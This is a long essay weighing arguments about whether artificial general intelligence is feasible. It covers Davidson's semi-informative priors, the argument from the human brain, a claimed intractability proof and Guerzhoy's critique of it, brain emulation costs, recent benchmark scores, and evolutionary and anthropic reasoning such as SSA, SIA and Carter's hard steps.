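AI forecasters have also used the record of past technologies. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort was going in, and that nobody had yet succeeded. He deliberately left out how close AI systems had come to AGI, so his figures are a starting point for a forecast.

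His method treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI. The most important input is the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year, 1956. If this is 1/N, the version of the method he mostly uses gives a chance of success within the first n years of

n ÷ (N + n − 1)

After n years of failure, the chance for the next year alone has fallen from 1/N to 1/(N + n).

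To choose N, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar to the one being forecast. He gave most weight to "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to develop". He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and judged from them that a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years was a conservative estimate. That makes the first-year probability 1/300, because 100 ÷ 399 is 25%.

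Davidson also considered mathematical conjectures, whose record suggests about 1/170, and technologies that transformed society, which he thought implied less than 1/130. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure. Starting from 1/300, 64 years of failure up to 2020 reduce the annual chance to 1/364, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives 4% as the first-trial probability, apparently a mix-up with this result.) After allowing for the rapid growth of AI research and computing, Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%.

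The class is limited to "feasible" technologies. Without that condition it would include alchemy, because alchemists seriously pursued an ambitious goal for centuries. To include AGI, Davidson has to say that it is feasible before anyone has built it, and he supports this by noting that experts regard it as feasible in principle. A natural example is supposed to provide evidence of feasibility at this stage. The success of earlier technologies in the class cannot provide it, because they were included for having succeeded.

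Davidson knew that his list favoured successes, and his first-year probability of 1/300 already includes a large discount for this. If every goal in the class eventually succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, his formula would give a first-year probability of 1/76 and a 57% chance of success within a hundred years. Starting from 1/300 gives 25% over the same period, about what one would get if a little over half of such goals could never succeed and the rest behaved like his 11 examples.

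The effect of dropping "feasible" depends on what the word means. If it means possible, Davidson calculated the effect himself. When he gave a 20% weight to AGI being impossible, which 64 years of failure to build it raised to 23%, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% to 3.2%. A natural example that ruled out impossibility would return the chance to 4.2%.

If "feasible" means achievable, the change could be larger, because the class would have to include every ambitious goal that serious people have pursued. Reviewers of the report suggested a class of very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and making gold cheaply from lead, but Davidson was not sure what probability that class would imply.

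People have met 8 of the 24 wishes on Boyle's list in about 360 years. Putting those numbers into Davidson's formula gives a rough first-year probability of 1/720 and a 2% chance of AGI by 2036, about half his figure. Counting the partly met wishes as successes raises these to 1/73 and about 10%. The 2% estimate is probably too low for a field like AI, because hardly anyone was working on most of Boyle's wishes for most of those 360 years. Still, the choice between a strict and a generous count changes the estimate by a factor of five, far more than the natural example changes it by ruling out the possibility that AGI is impossible.

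## The argument from the human brain to artificial general intelligence

Davidson counted AGI as feasible because experts regard it as feasible in principle. People usually justify that view by pointing to the human brain. The argument has four premises.

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. Whatever a physical system does, the laws of nature allow a machine that does the same.
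4. People can find the design of such a machine and afford to build it.

The first three premises together imply that AGI is possible. To conclude that it is achievable, one also needs premise 4.

People often combine premises 3 and 4 into one claim, that we could build a machine that does what the brain does. This hides premise 4, which the brain does little to support. According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, AI researchers have taken the theoretical possibility of explaining thought as computation to imply that building a thinking computer is practical. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's reply to this sort of inference, that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

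Suppose someone gives each of the first three premises a 95% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, and gives premise 4 a 50% chance of coming true this century. The argument then supports a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, that AGI is possible, and about 43% that it is achievable this century. These figures are minimums because AGI might still be possible if a premise is false, since a machine could reach human performance without doing what a brain does. An objection to a premise weakens the argument from the brain, but doesn't by itself show that AGI is out of reach.

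### Whether the brain is the right example

We have only seen brains produce intelligent behaviour as part of a body, and much of what people can do comes from growing up among other people. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers presumably had brains as good as their neighbours', but they didn't know how to prepare the local food safely. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in near isolation until she was 13, later learned many words but never normal grammar.

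One can answer this objection by enlarging the example from a brain to a person brought up in a society. A person is also a physical system, so premises 2 and 3 apply as before. The change does affect premise 4, because engineers may now have to supply substitutes for a body, a childhood and a culture. Culture looks like the easiest of these to supply, because people have written so much of it down. It is less clear how much a body matters. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor whom a stroke almost completely paralysed in 1995, dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. But he had lived in a working body for more than forty years, so his case shows only that an adult mind can keep working after the body is paralysed.

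The other worry about premise 1 is that people are not fully general. Taking human performance as the standard deals with tasks that no human can learn, but other difficulties remain. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so small. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers without writing something down. Some of our generality therefore comes from pen and paper, which engineers can easily give a machine.

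The argument is also weaker if AGI means expert performance in every field at once. No single person is an expert surgeon, patent lawyer and number theorist. The human brain shows that one system can learn any one of these trades, but not that it can master all of them. The nearest natural example of expertise in every field is a whole society. This probably doesn't matter much in practice, since engineers could copy a machine that can learn any one trade and have each copy learn a different one.

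### Whether a machine can do what a brain does

Premise 2 is less controversial than it sounds. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 52% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 32% the view that it isn't. But the argument requires physical causes only for the part of the mind that affects what people say and do. Although Chalmers himself thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical, his paper *The Singularity* (2010) treats the brain as a machine, a complex system of parts that follow laws. Only someone who thinks that a soul or something similar intervenes in the brain and improves its performance has to reject the premise.

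The strongest support for premise 3 comes from the theory of computation. In 1985 Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Brains are finite physical systems, so a suitable program could do whatever a brain does. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", Deutsch concluded that AGI must be possible, but wrote that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades because it lacked a philosophical account of how minds create new explanations. He thus accepted premises 1 to 3 but thought that nobody was close to satisfying premise 4.

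Universality puts no limit on the time and memory a simulation may need. An ordinary computer that tracked every possible state of 300 quantum particles, each with two basic states, would have to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth in memory, and a useful simulation of a brain surely needs much less detail. Brains are warm and noisy, and people lose neurons throughout their lives without losing their abilities, so those abilities can't depend on the exact state of every particle. How much detail does matter is an open question, and the time and memory a simulation needs depend heavily on the answer.

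The physicist Roger Penrose denies that an ordinary computer could do everything a brain does. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books, he argued from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of rules for proving facts about whole numbers is consistent, strong enough, and can be applied by a computer, then there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose says that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so must be doing something other than following the rules.

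But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody could check the consistency of a set of rules complicated enough to describe all of a mathematician's thinking, and real mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. A computer running those rules would be in the same position.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later suggested that the extra ability comes from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that heat would destroy such quantum states in less than a trillionth of a second, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff has disputed the calculation. Penrose thinks the process is physical, and Chalmers points out that, if Penrose is right, engineers could build machines that use it too. Penrose's argument therefore concerns which kind of machine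 could match a brain, and does not refute premise 3 in its general form.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that mathematics cannot model a system like the brain well enough. They say that a brain is open to its surroundings, that the way its parts interact keeps changing, and that its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour.

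This would be a serious objection if the goal were to predict what a particular person will do. Weather is also too complex for any model to tell us whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but a weather model that runs for a simulated year still produces realistic seasons and storms. Likewise, a machine needs to behave intelligently, but it doesn't need to do what a particular brain would have done.

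Landgrebe and Smith could answer that weather models rest on equations that physicists already had, while nobody has the equations of the brain. That is true, but the lack of equations is an obstacle to finding the machine, which falls under premise 4. Engineers also build translation and chess programs by training them on examples, without writing equations for either task. Researchers can test whether training prepares a program for situations unlike those in the examples, and it seems too early to rule that out in principle.

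Another famous objection is that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers to questions passed in from outside are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He argued that simulating a brain is not enough for understanding either, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet.

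Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room gives good answers, so it can't be a reason to doubt that a machine could give them. The storm comparison isn't a reason to doubt it either. A simulated storm can't produce water, but most products of thought are information, which a simulation can produce. A simulated calculation yields the real answer, and a simulated chess player's moves can be played on a real board. If Searle is right, there could be an AGI that understands nothing, but it would still meet the definition used here. Chalmers also sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

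### A claimed proof that learning cannot find the machine

One objection to premise 4 is mathematical. Most AI systems learn from examples, and van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that nobody can produce human-like or human-level thinking this way in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer who can sample pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, with n digits in s, and a distribution D determines how often each pair comes up. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

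Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s, and the vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 64 of them human-like in each situation, and situations are 100 digits long. Random guessing produces a human-like behaviour 6.25% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n, the program has to do so at least 7.25% of the time, and the engineer's method may fail to find such a program in 99 attempts out of 100.

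The other conditions are generous too. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Because van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation, some program that behaves like a human must exist. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

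"Intractable" here means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof shows that a fast learning method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In this problem, someone receives samples of strings, each labeled 0 or 1. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either a short, efficient program always predicts the label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most experts believe there is no fast method.

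Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. One could treat the strings as situations and the attached digits as behaviours, run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, almost certainly no perfect program exists. The method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, there is no such method.

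Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that D changes its meaning partway through the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a learning method that works for every distribution from which a program can quickly draw samples. They have shown that no fast method can learn all of these. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s, and it doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

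Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same steps would imply that no program can learn to label ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability is about what happens as n grows, but n can grow in Guerzhoy's other example. There, the same steps would imply that no program can learn to tell pictures of below-average brightness from brighter ones, although averaging the pixels is quick however large the picture is.

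The mistake is like arguing that a particular sudoku must be hard because sudokus of arbitrary size are hard in general, when this one might have a single empty square. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players mostly obey the rules, for instance), and a learning method may have built-in preferences, which machine-learning researchers call inductive biases, that happen to suit that structure. The networks that first did well on ImageNet worked partly because their design suited natural images.

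Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict. For example, people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and no method will learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy thinks such cases are uninteresting because the learner fails only for lack of the key. He also notes that the problem may become much easier if the data include people's working as well as their answers. A successful repair would need a hard case that matters and a precise definition of "human-like".

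Guerzhoy is right about the proof. He doesn't claim to have shown that people can build AGI by training on data, and he allows that we may never find the right inductive biases. Without the proof, van Rooij and colleagues' claim is a conjecture about human behaviour, to weigh against what trained systems do.

That comparison looks awkward for van Rooij and colleagues, because the theorem's standard is so low. A chatbot's reply is far more likely than a random string of characters to be something a human might have said. They maintain that existing systems still fail the standard, and that any resemblance to humans disappears under rigorous testing. They can fairly say that no result at one size refutes a claim about how the computation required grows with size. But the theorem doesn't say at what size that computation becomes prohibitive, and the situations people deal with have limited length.

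Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests that a learned model can cope with data from a process that is too hard to compute by using a probability distribution that it can compute. Similarly, a forecaster who can't calculate the path of every raincloud can still give a 70% chance of rain.

### Why brains do not refute the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning from samples of human behaviour is an intractable way to find a program that behaves like a human. The existence of brains doesn't refute this. It is evidence that such a program exists, which van Rooij and colleagues already assume, but brains didn't come about through someone studying samples of human behaviour.

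Children learn from the behaviour of the people around them, but they begin with a brain that evolution has already shaped. That supports Guerzhoy's point about inductive biases, since it shows that a learner with the right starting structure can succeed, though it leaves open whether engineers can find that structure.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a stronger version of the argument from nature. Suppose the usual assumption that hard search problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP) implies that any physical process would need an astronomical amount of time to produce creatures with human-level language. Then either the assumption is false, or such creatures arose on Earth through an exponentially unlikely event, which we know about only because it produced us. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption than to believe in the event.

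This is a problem for anyone who thinks that human-level intelligence is intractable to produce by any means. The theorem, even if it were sound, would apply only to an engineer who has to reproduce a particular pattern of behaviour. Evolution had no such target. It kept whatever helped animals survive, and human intelligence came out of that process. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore believe their theorem without believing that people are the result of an astronomically lucky accident.

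### Copying the brain

The engineer in the theorem sees only what people do. The theorem therefore doesn't cover looking inside a brain and copying its parts, which would provide much more information. Copying the parts is also the most literal way to use the brain as a template. A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a brain's parts and how they affect one another, at a chosen level of biological detail. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing a survey of the field, building one requires recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring, and modeling the result on a computer.

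Chalmers made emulation the basis of an argument for AI at the human level:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "before long" he meant within centuries. "Defeaters" are events that stop people from using the capacity, such as a global catastrophe or a decision not to build artificial general intelligence. He also gave an argument from evolution.

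Emulation is attractive because engineers would not have to understand intelligence first. If they copied each part of the brain accurately and connected the copies in the same way, they should get the same behaviour. They would need to measure an existing design and run the result, rather than find a design themselves. The Alignment Forum page *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* suggests that the most debated issue is perhaps whether an emulation would be conscious, or whether intelligence requires consciousness. For AGI defined by performance, the weakest step is the capacity to emulate, because that step now includes all the difficulties of premise 4.

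Interest in the practical side of brain emulation grew after a workshop at Oxford in May 2007, which led to a detailed roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The roadmap divided the job into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model, and simulating it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could achieve emulation by extending existing technology, and a summary of the roadmap contrasts emulation with artificial intelligence in this respect. AI has advanced much faster since then.

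Their estimates of the computing needed ranged from about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simple model neurons to 10²⁵ for one that also tracks the chemistry inside cells. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, but nobody had the data to simulate a human brain on it. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the bottleneck is data rather than hardware or algorithms, and no organism's entire brain has been recorded at the resolution of single neurons.

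Wiring alone isn't enough to copy even a small brain. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but there is still no simulated worm that most of them would accept as a faithful copy. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, and some signals travel outside the wiring.

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and an international team published the wiring of an adult's brain in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help to start feeding. That is impressive for so crude a model, but the simulated neurons do not learn, so it is still far from a fly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that brains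 with fewer than a million neurons could perhaps be faithfully emulated within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Mapping larger brains would be much more expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the images would cost $200 million to $300 million. Checking by hand that software had traced the connections correctly would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same price the checking alone would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

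Mapping the wiring of a human brain would cost about ten trillion dollars at the current price per neuron. Nobody expects to pay that, because better software should do most of the checking. The price per neuron would have to fall about a thousandfold to bring the total down to about ten billion dollars, which might well happen over a few decades. But the map would show only the wiring. Engineers would still have to work out how the neurons behave, which nobody has fully done for the worm C. elegans, and the human brain has several hundred million times as many neurons.

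*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world are dedicated to brain emulation itself. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article by the Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute that contributed to the survey, describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. People who have spent years on a project tend to be hopeful about it, and forecasts of fusion power have long sounded similar.

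Emulation gives premise 4 reasonable support on the scale of centuries that Chalmers had in mind, but much less support for AGI this century and hardly any for AGI soon. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo based on the 2025 survey, asks whether emulations could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence safer. This assumes that engineers may well develop superintelligence without emulation.

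### What the systems of 2026 change

For most of the history of AI, the brain was the only evidence that anything could have general intelligence. If a machine now has even part of it, that machine shows that people can build that part, which a brain can't show. How much the argument from the brain still matters depends on how general current systems are.

One of the harder tests for AI systems is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

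The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, disputed that Astra is AGI. According to Guerzhoy, Marcus's case against language models is partly that they can't represent what human-level language requires, and partly that producing such language is intractable. Sceptics can point to the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores, because it came from the software around the model. The gap isn't decisive, since people also do much better with a notebook.

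Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that a high score on one test doesn't show that a system can do virtually any cognitive task. The definition covers months of work on a badly specified problem as well as short games. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. As a general rule, this claim would be hard to refute, because one could always blame a success on a lax test. It would be more useful to say in advance which tasks a system that only appears generally intelligent should fail, and then test it on them.

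On either view of Astra, the argument from the brain is needed for less than it was ten years ago. Anyone who thinks current systems are already general doesn't need it, and anyone who thinks they fall short can use it only for the abilities still missing, such as learning a new job over several months. Brains show that a physical system can have those abilities too, but not that today's methods will reach them. Guerzhoy thinks that if a machine with human-level language ever exists, people will see it working before anyone proves that one is possible.

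## What evolution's success says about how hard intelligence is to build

The weakest premise in the argument from the brain is that people can find a design for a thinking machine and afford to build it. Evolution seems to support this premise, because natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, by keeping random changes that helped, so engineers who have a plan ought to be able to produce intelligence too.

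The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued along these lines since the 1970s. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote him as saying that nature's several examples of intelligence should give us "great confidence" of matching them "in short order". He compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. Chalmers later set out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

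1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Hardly anyone who accepts evolution will dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is much less certain. Carl Shulman, who works on forecasting AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found two arguments for it.

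### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the argument from problem difficulty. If evolution produced human intelligence, then the problem was not extremely hard for evolution. So it isn't extremely hard for engineers either, and they will probably solve it before too long. The argument doesn't depend on which method the engineers use.

The other is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, test them, keep the best, vary those at random and repeat. If computers become fast enough to match all the selection that led to human beings, engineers could get a comparable result by running such an algorithm, even without understanding how the winning program worked.

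Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also needs a reason to think that engineers can solve a problem that evolution solved. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard a problem is. People can use theory and foresight, and they have made fire, supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which are all relatively hard for evolution to produce.

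But engineers have far less time and far fewer trials than evolution had, and they still can't build cheap artificial photosynthesis or self-copying machines. So a problem's difficulty for evolution usually, but not always, limits how hard it is for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about engineers has to rest on evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

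### Why our own existence may tell us little

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the fact that people evolved is evidence for one of two scenarios over the other. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", there is no such path, and evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

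In both scenarios, every civilisation that studies its own past finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no civilisations. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave observers. If we would see the same thing in either scenario, seeing it gives us no reason to favour one over the other.

The effect does not apply to most of what evolution has produced. Shulman's example is sonar. People could exist without bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Finding bats is therefore evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning applies to flight. Birds, bats and insects are not our ancestors, and each group evolved flight separately, so they show that flight is fairly easy to evolve. This weakens Moravec's comparison, because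 human intelligence, unlike flight, had to evolve for anyone to be asking how hard it was.

The selection effect also requires a universe big enough for somebody to exist in either scenario. The observable universe has very roughly 10²⁴ planets. If there were no others, Hard Intelligence would make it almost certain that nobody existed, and our existence would be strong evidence against it. Many cosmologists think the whole universe is much larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite, in which case some civilisations would arise even under Hard Intelligence.

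Some people reject the reasoning altogether. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection by Daniel Whitmire, which concerns the origin of life rather than of intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued that the probability of finding life on our own planet is 1 whether life starts easily or not, so finding it teaches us nothing. Whitmire replies that this misuses old evidence. He thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it happened, and that probability is higher if life starts easily. His reply works if we can treat Earth as a planet chosen before anyone knew its history, but Carter would say that nobody could have chosen it that way. Philosophers have two main proposals for how to reason from one's own existence, which is the question in dispute here.

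### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should also take their own existence as evidence that many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. He puts each person alone in a numbered room. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. Later you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

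| Probability of heads | On waking | After learning that the room is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

With SSA, waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, since everyone wakes up whichever way it lands. A low room number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. With SIA, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The low room number then brings the odds back to even.

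Suppose a universe contains a thousand living planets, and there is an equal chance that intelligence arises on all of them or on only ten. If all you know is that you belong to a civilisation, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves the odds even, as long as the reference class contains only civilisations. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it 100 times as likely that intelligence arises on all the planets as on only ten.

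With Shulman and Bostrom's actual scenarios, SIA multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That would overwhelm any evidence scientists could realistically collect, even evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable. But the age of the Earth and the lack of visible aliens are some evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. If it arose quickly on nearly every planet, few civilisations would live on a planet as old as ours and see no sign of aliens. SIA may therefore favour intelligence that usually takes a few billion years to evolve and doesn't always succeed.

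Shulman's slides give the intuition behind the self-indication assumption (SIA). A radio station tosses a coin and rings one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely than heads. Under SIA, being born is like getting the call. But the people whose phones stay silent are real people who could have been called, and it is unclear whether there is anyone who could have been born and wasn't.

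Many people also find it hard to accept that, under SIA, anyone who gives any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Defenders of SIA can accept this, and for them the evolutionary argument is well supported. I am wary of a principle that settles how hard brains are to evolve without any evidence from biology. SSA at least leaves the question open to evidence from the history of life.

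### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved outside the human line. Shulman and Bostrom suppose it is equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals that are not our ancestors.

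The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, and they use tools, remember things and signal to one another by sight. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

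Evolution got from something like a worm to learning, memory and tool use several times on Earth. If any step in between had needed extraordinary luck, we would expect to see only one line of clever animals, our own.

This leaves two places where extraordinary luck could be hiding. One is at or before the worm. All these animals inherited nerve cells from it, and perhaps some less visible feature that made their brains easy to enlarge. Eyes are a warning here. They evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. (Some biologists think that comb jellies evolved nerve cells independently, which would make nerve cells look easier.)

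The hard step could also lie between the cleverest animals and us. A crow's brain may work in a way that could never grow into a human one, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner. We know of no species outside our own branch of the primates that reached human-level ability. That would suggest that the step is hard, except that the first species to get there may prevent any others from doing so. People have driven many species extinct and become the dominant tool-users, so we would probably be alone even if human intelligence were easy to evolve from a crow's.

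Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) report in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that other species have, to a lesser degree, nearly every ability that seems to matter for technology, including tool use, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour. They also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. But Neanderthals shared an ancestor with us within roughly the last million years, so even if they were as intelligent as we are, both species may have inherited much of that intelligence from the shared ancestor.

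### Carter's hard steps

Carter used the timing of our arrival to argue that intelligence is rare. In 1983 he pointed out that people appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, while the Sun's normal life is about 10 billion years. He found it strange that these numbers are so close, because he saw no reason for the pace of evolution to depend on how long a star burns.

Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if nothing cut the process short. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He thought it would be an implausible coincidence if the average were about equal to the Sun's lifetime. He concluded that the average is much longer than the lifetimes of stars. Intelligence would then evolve on only a few planets, by luck, and usually late.

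Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. His original candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

The mathematics is simpler than it looks. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time T, that intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one has happened. Now consider only the rare planets where all n steps happened in time. On those planets the steps fall like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The average time of the last step is

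T × n ÷ (n + 1)

and the chance that the last step has happened by time t is (t ÷ T)ⁿ.

The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and by most estimates the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, so T is about 5.6 billion years. We arrived about 80% of the way through that period. Setting n ÷ (n + 1) equal to 0.8 gives n = 4, and *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability* also gives about four steps. Carter's original figure for T, 10 billion years, gives roughly one.

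The formula also limits how many hard steps there are likely to have been. With seven, intelligence would appear as early as ours did on 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where it evolves. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is two in ten billion. So it is very unlikely that the evolution of our brains depended on hundreds of lucky steps.

We can learn almost nothing from the timing of evolution's steps about how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with an example about picking locks by trial and error. Suppose that someone has one hour to open five locks, that we hear only about people who succeed, and that the locks would normally take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The two easy locks open quickly. The three hard ones each take about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. A lock that normally takes a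 million years would also take about a quarter of an hour in the cases we hear about. Similarly, the Earth's history would look much the same whether a step normally takes 20 billion years or happens on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

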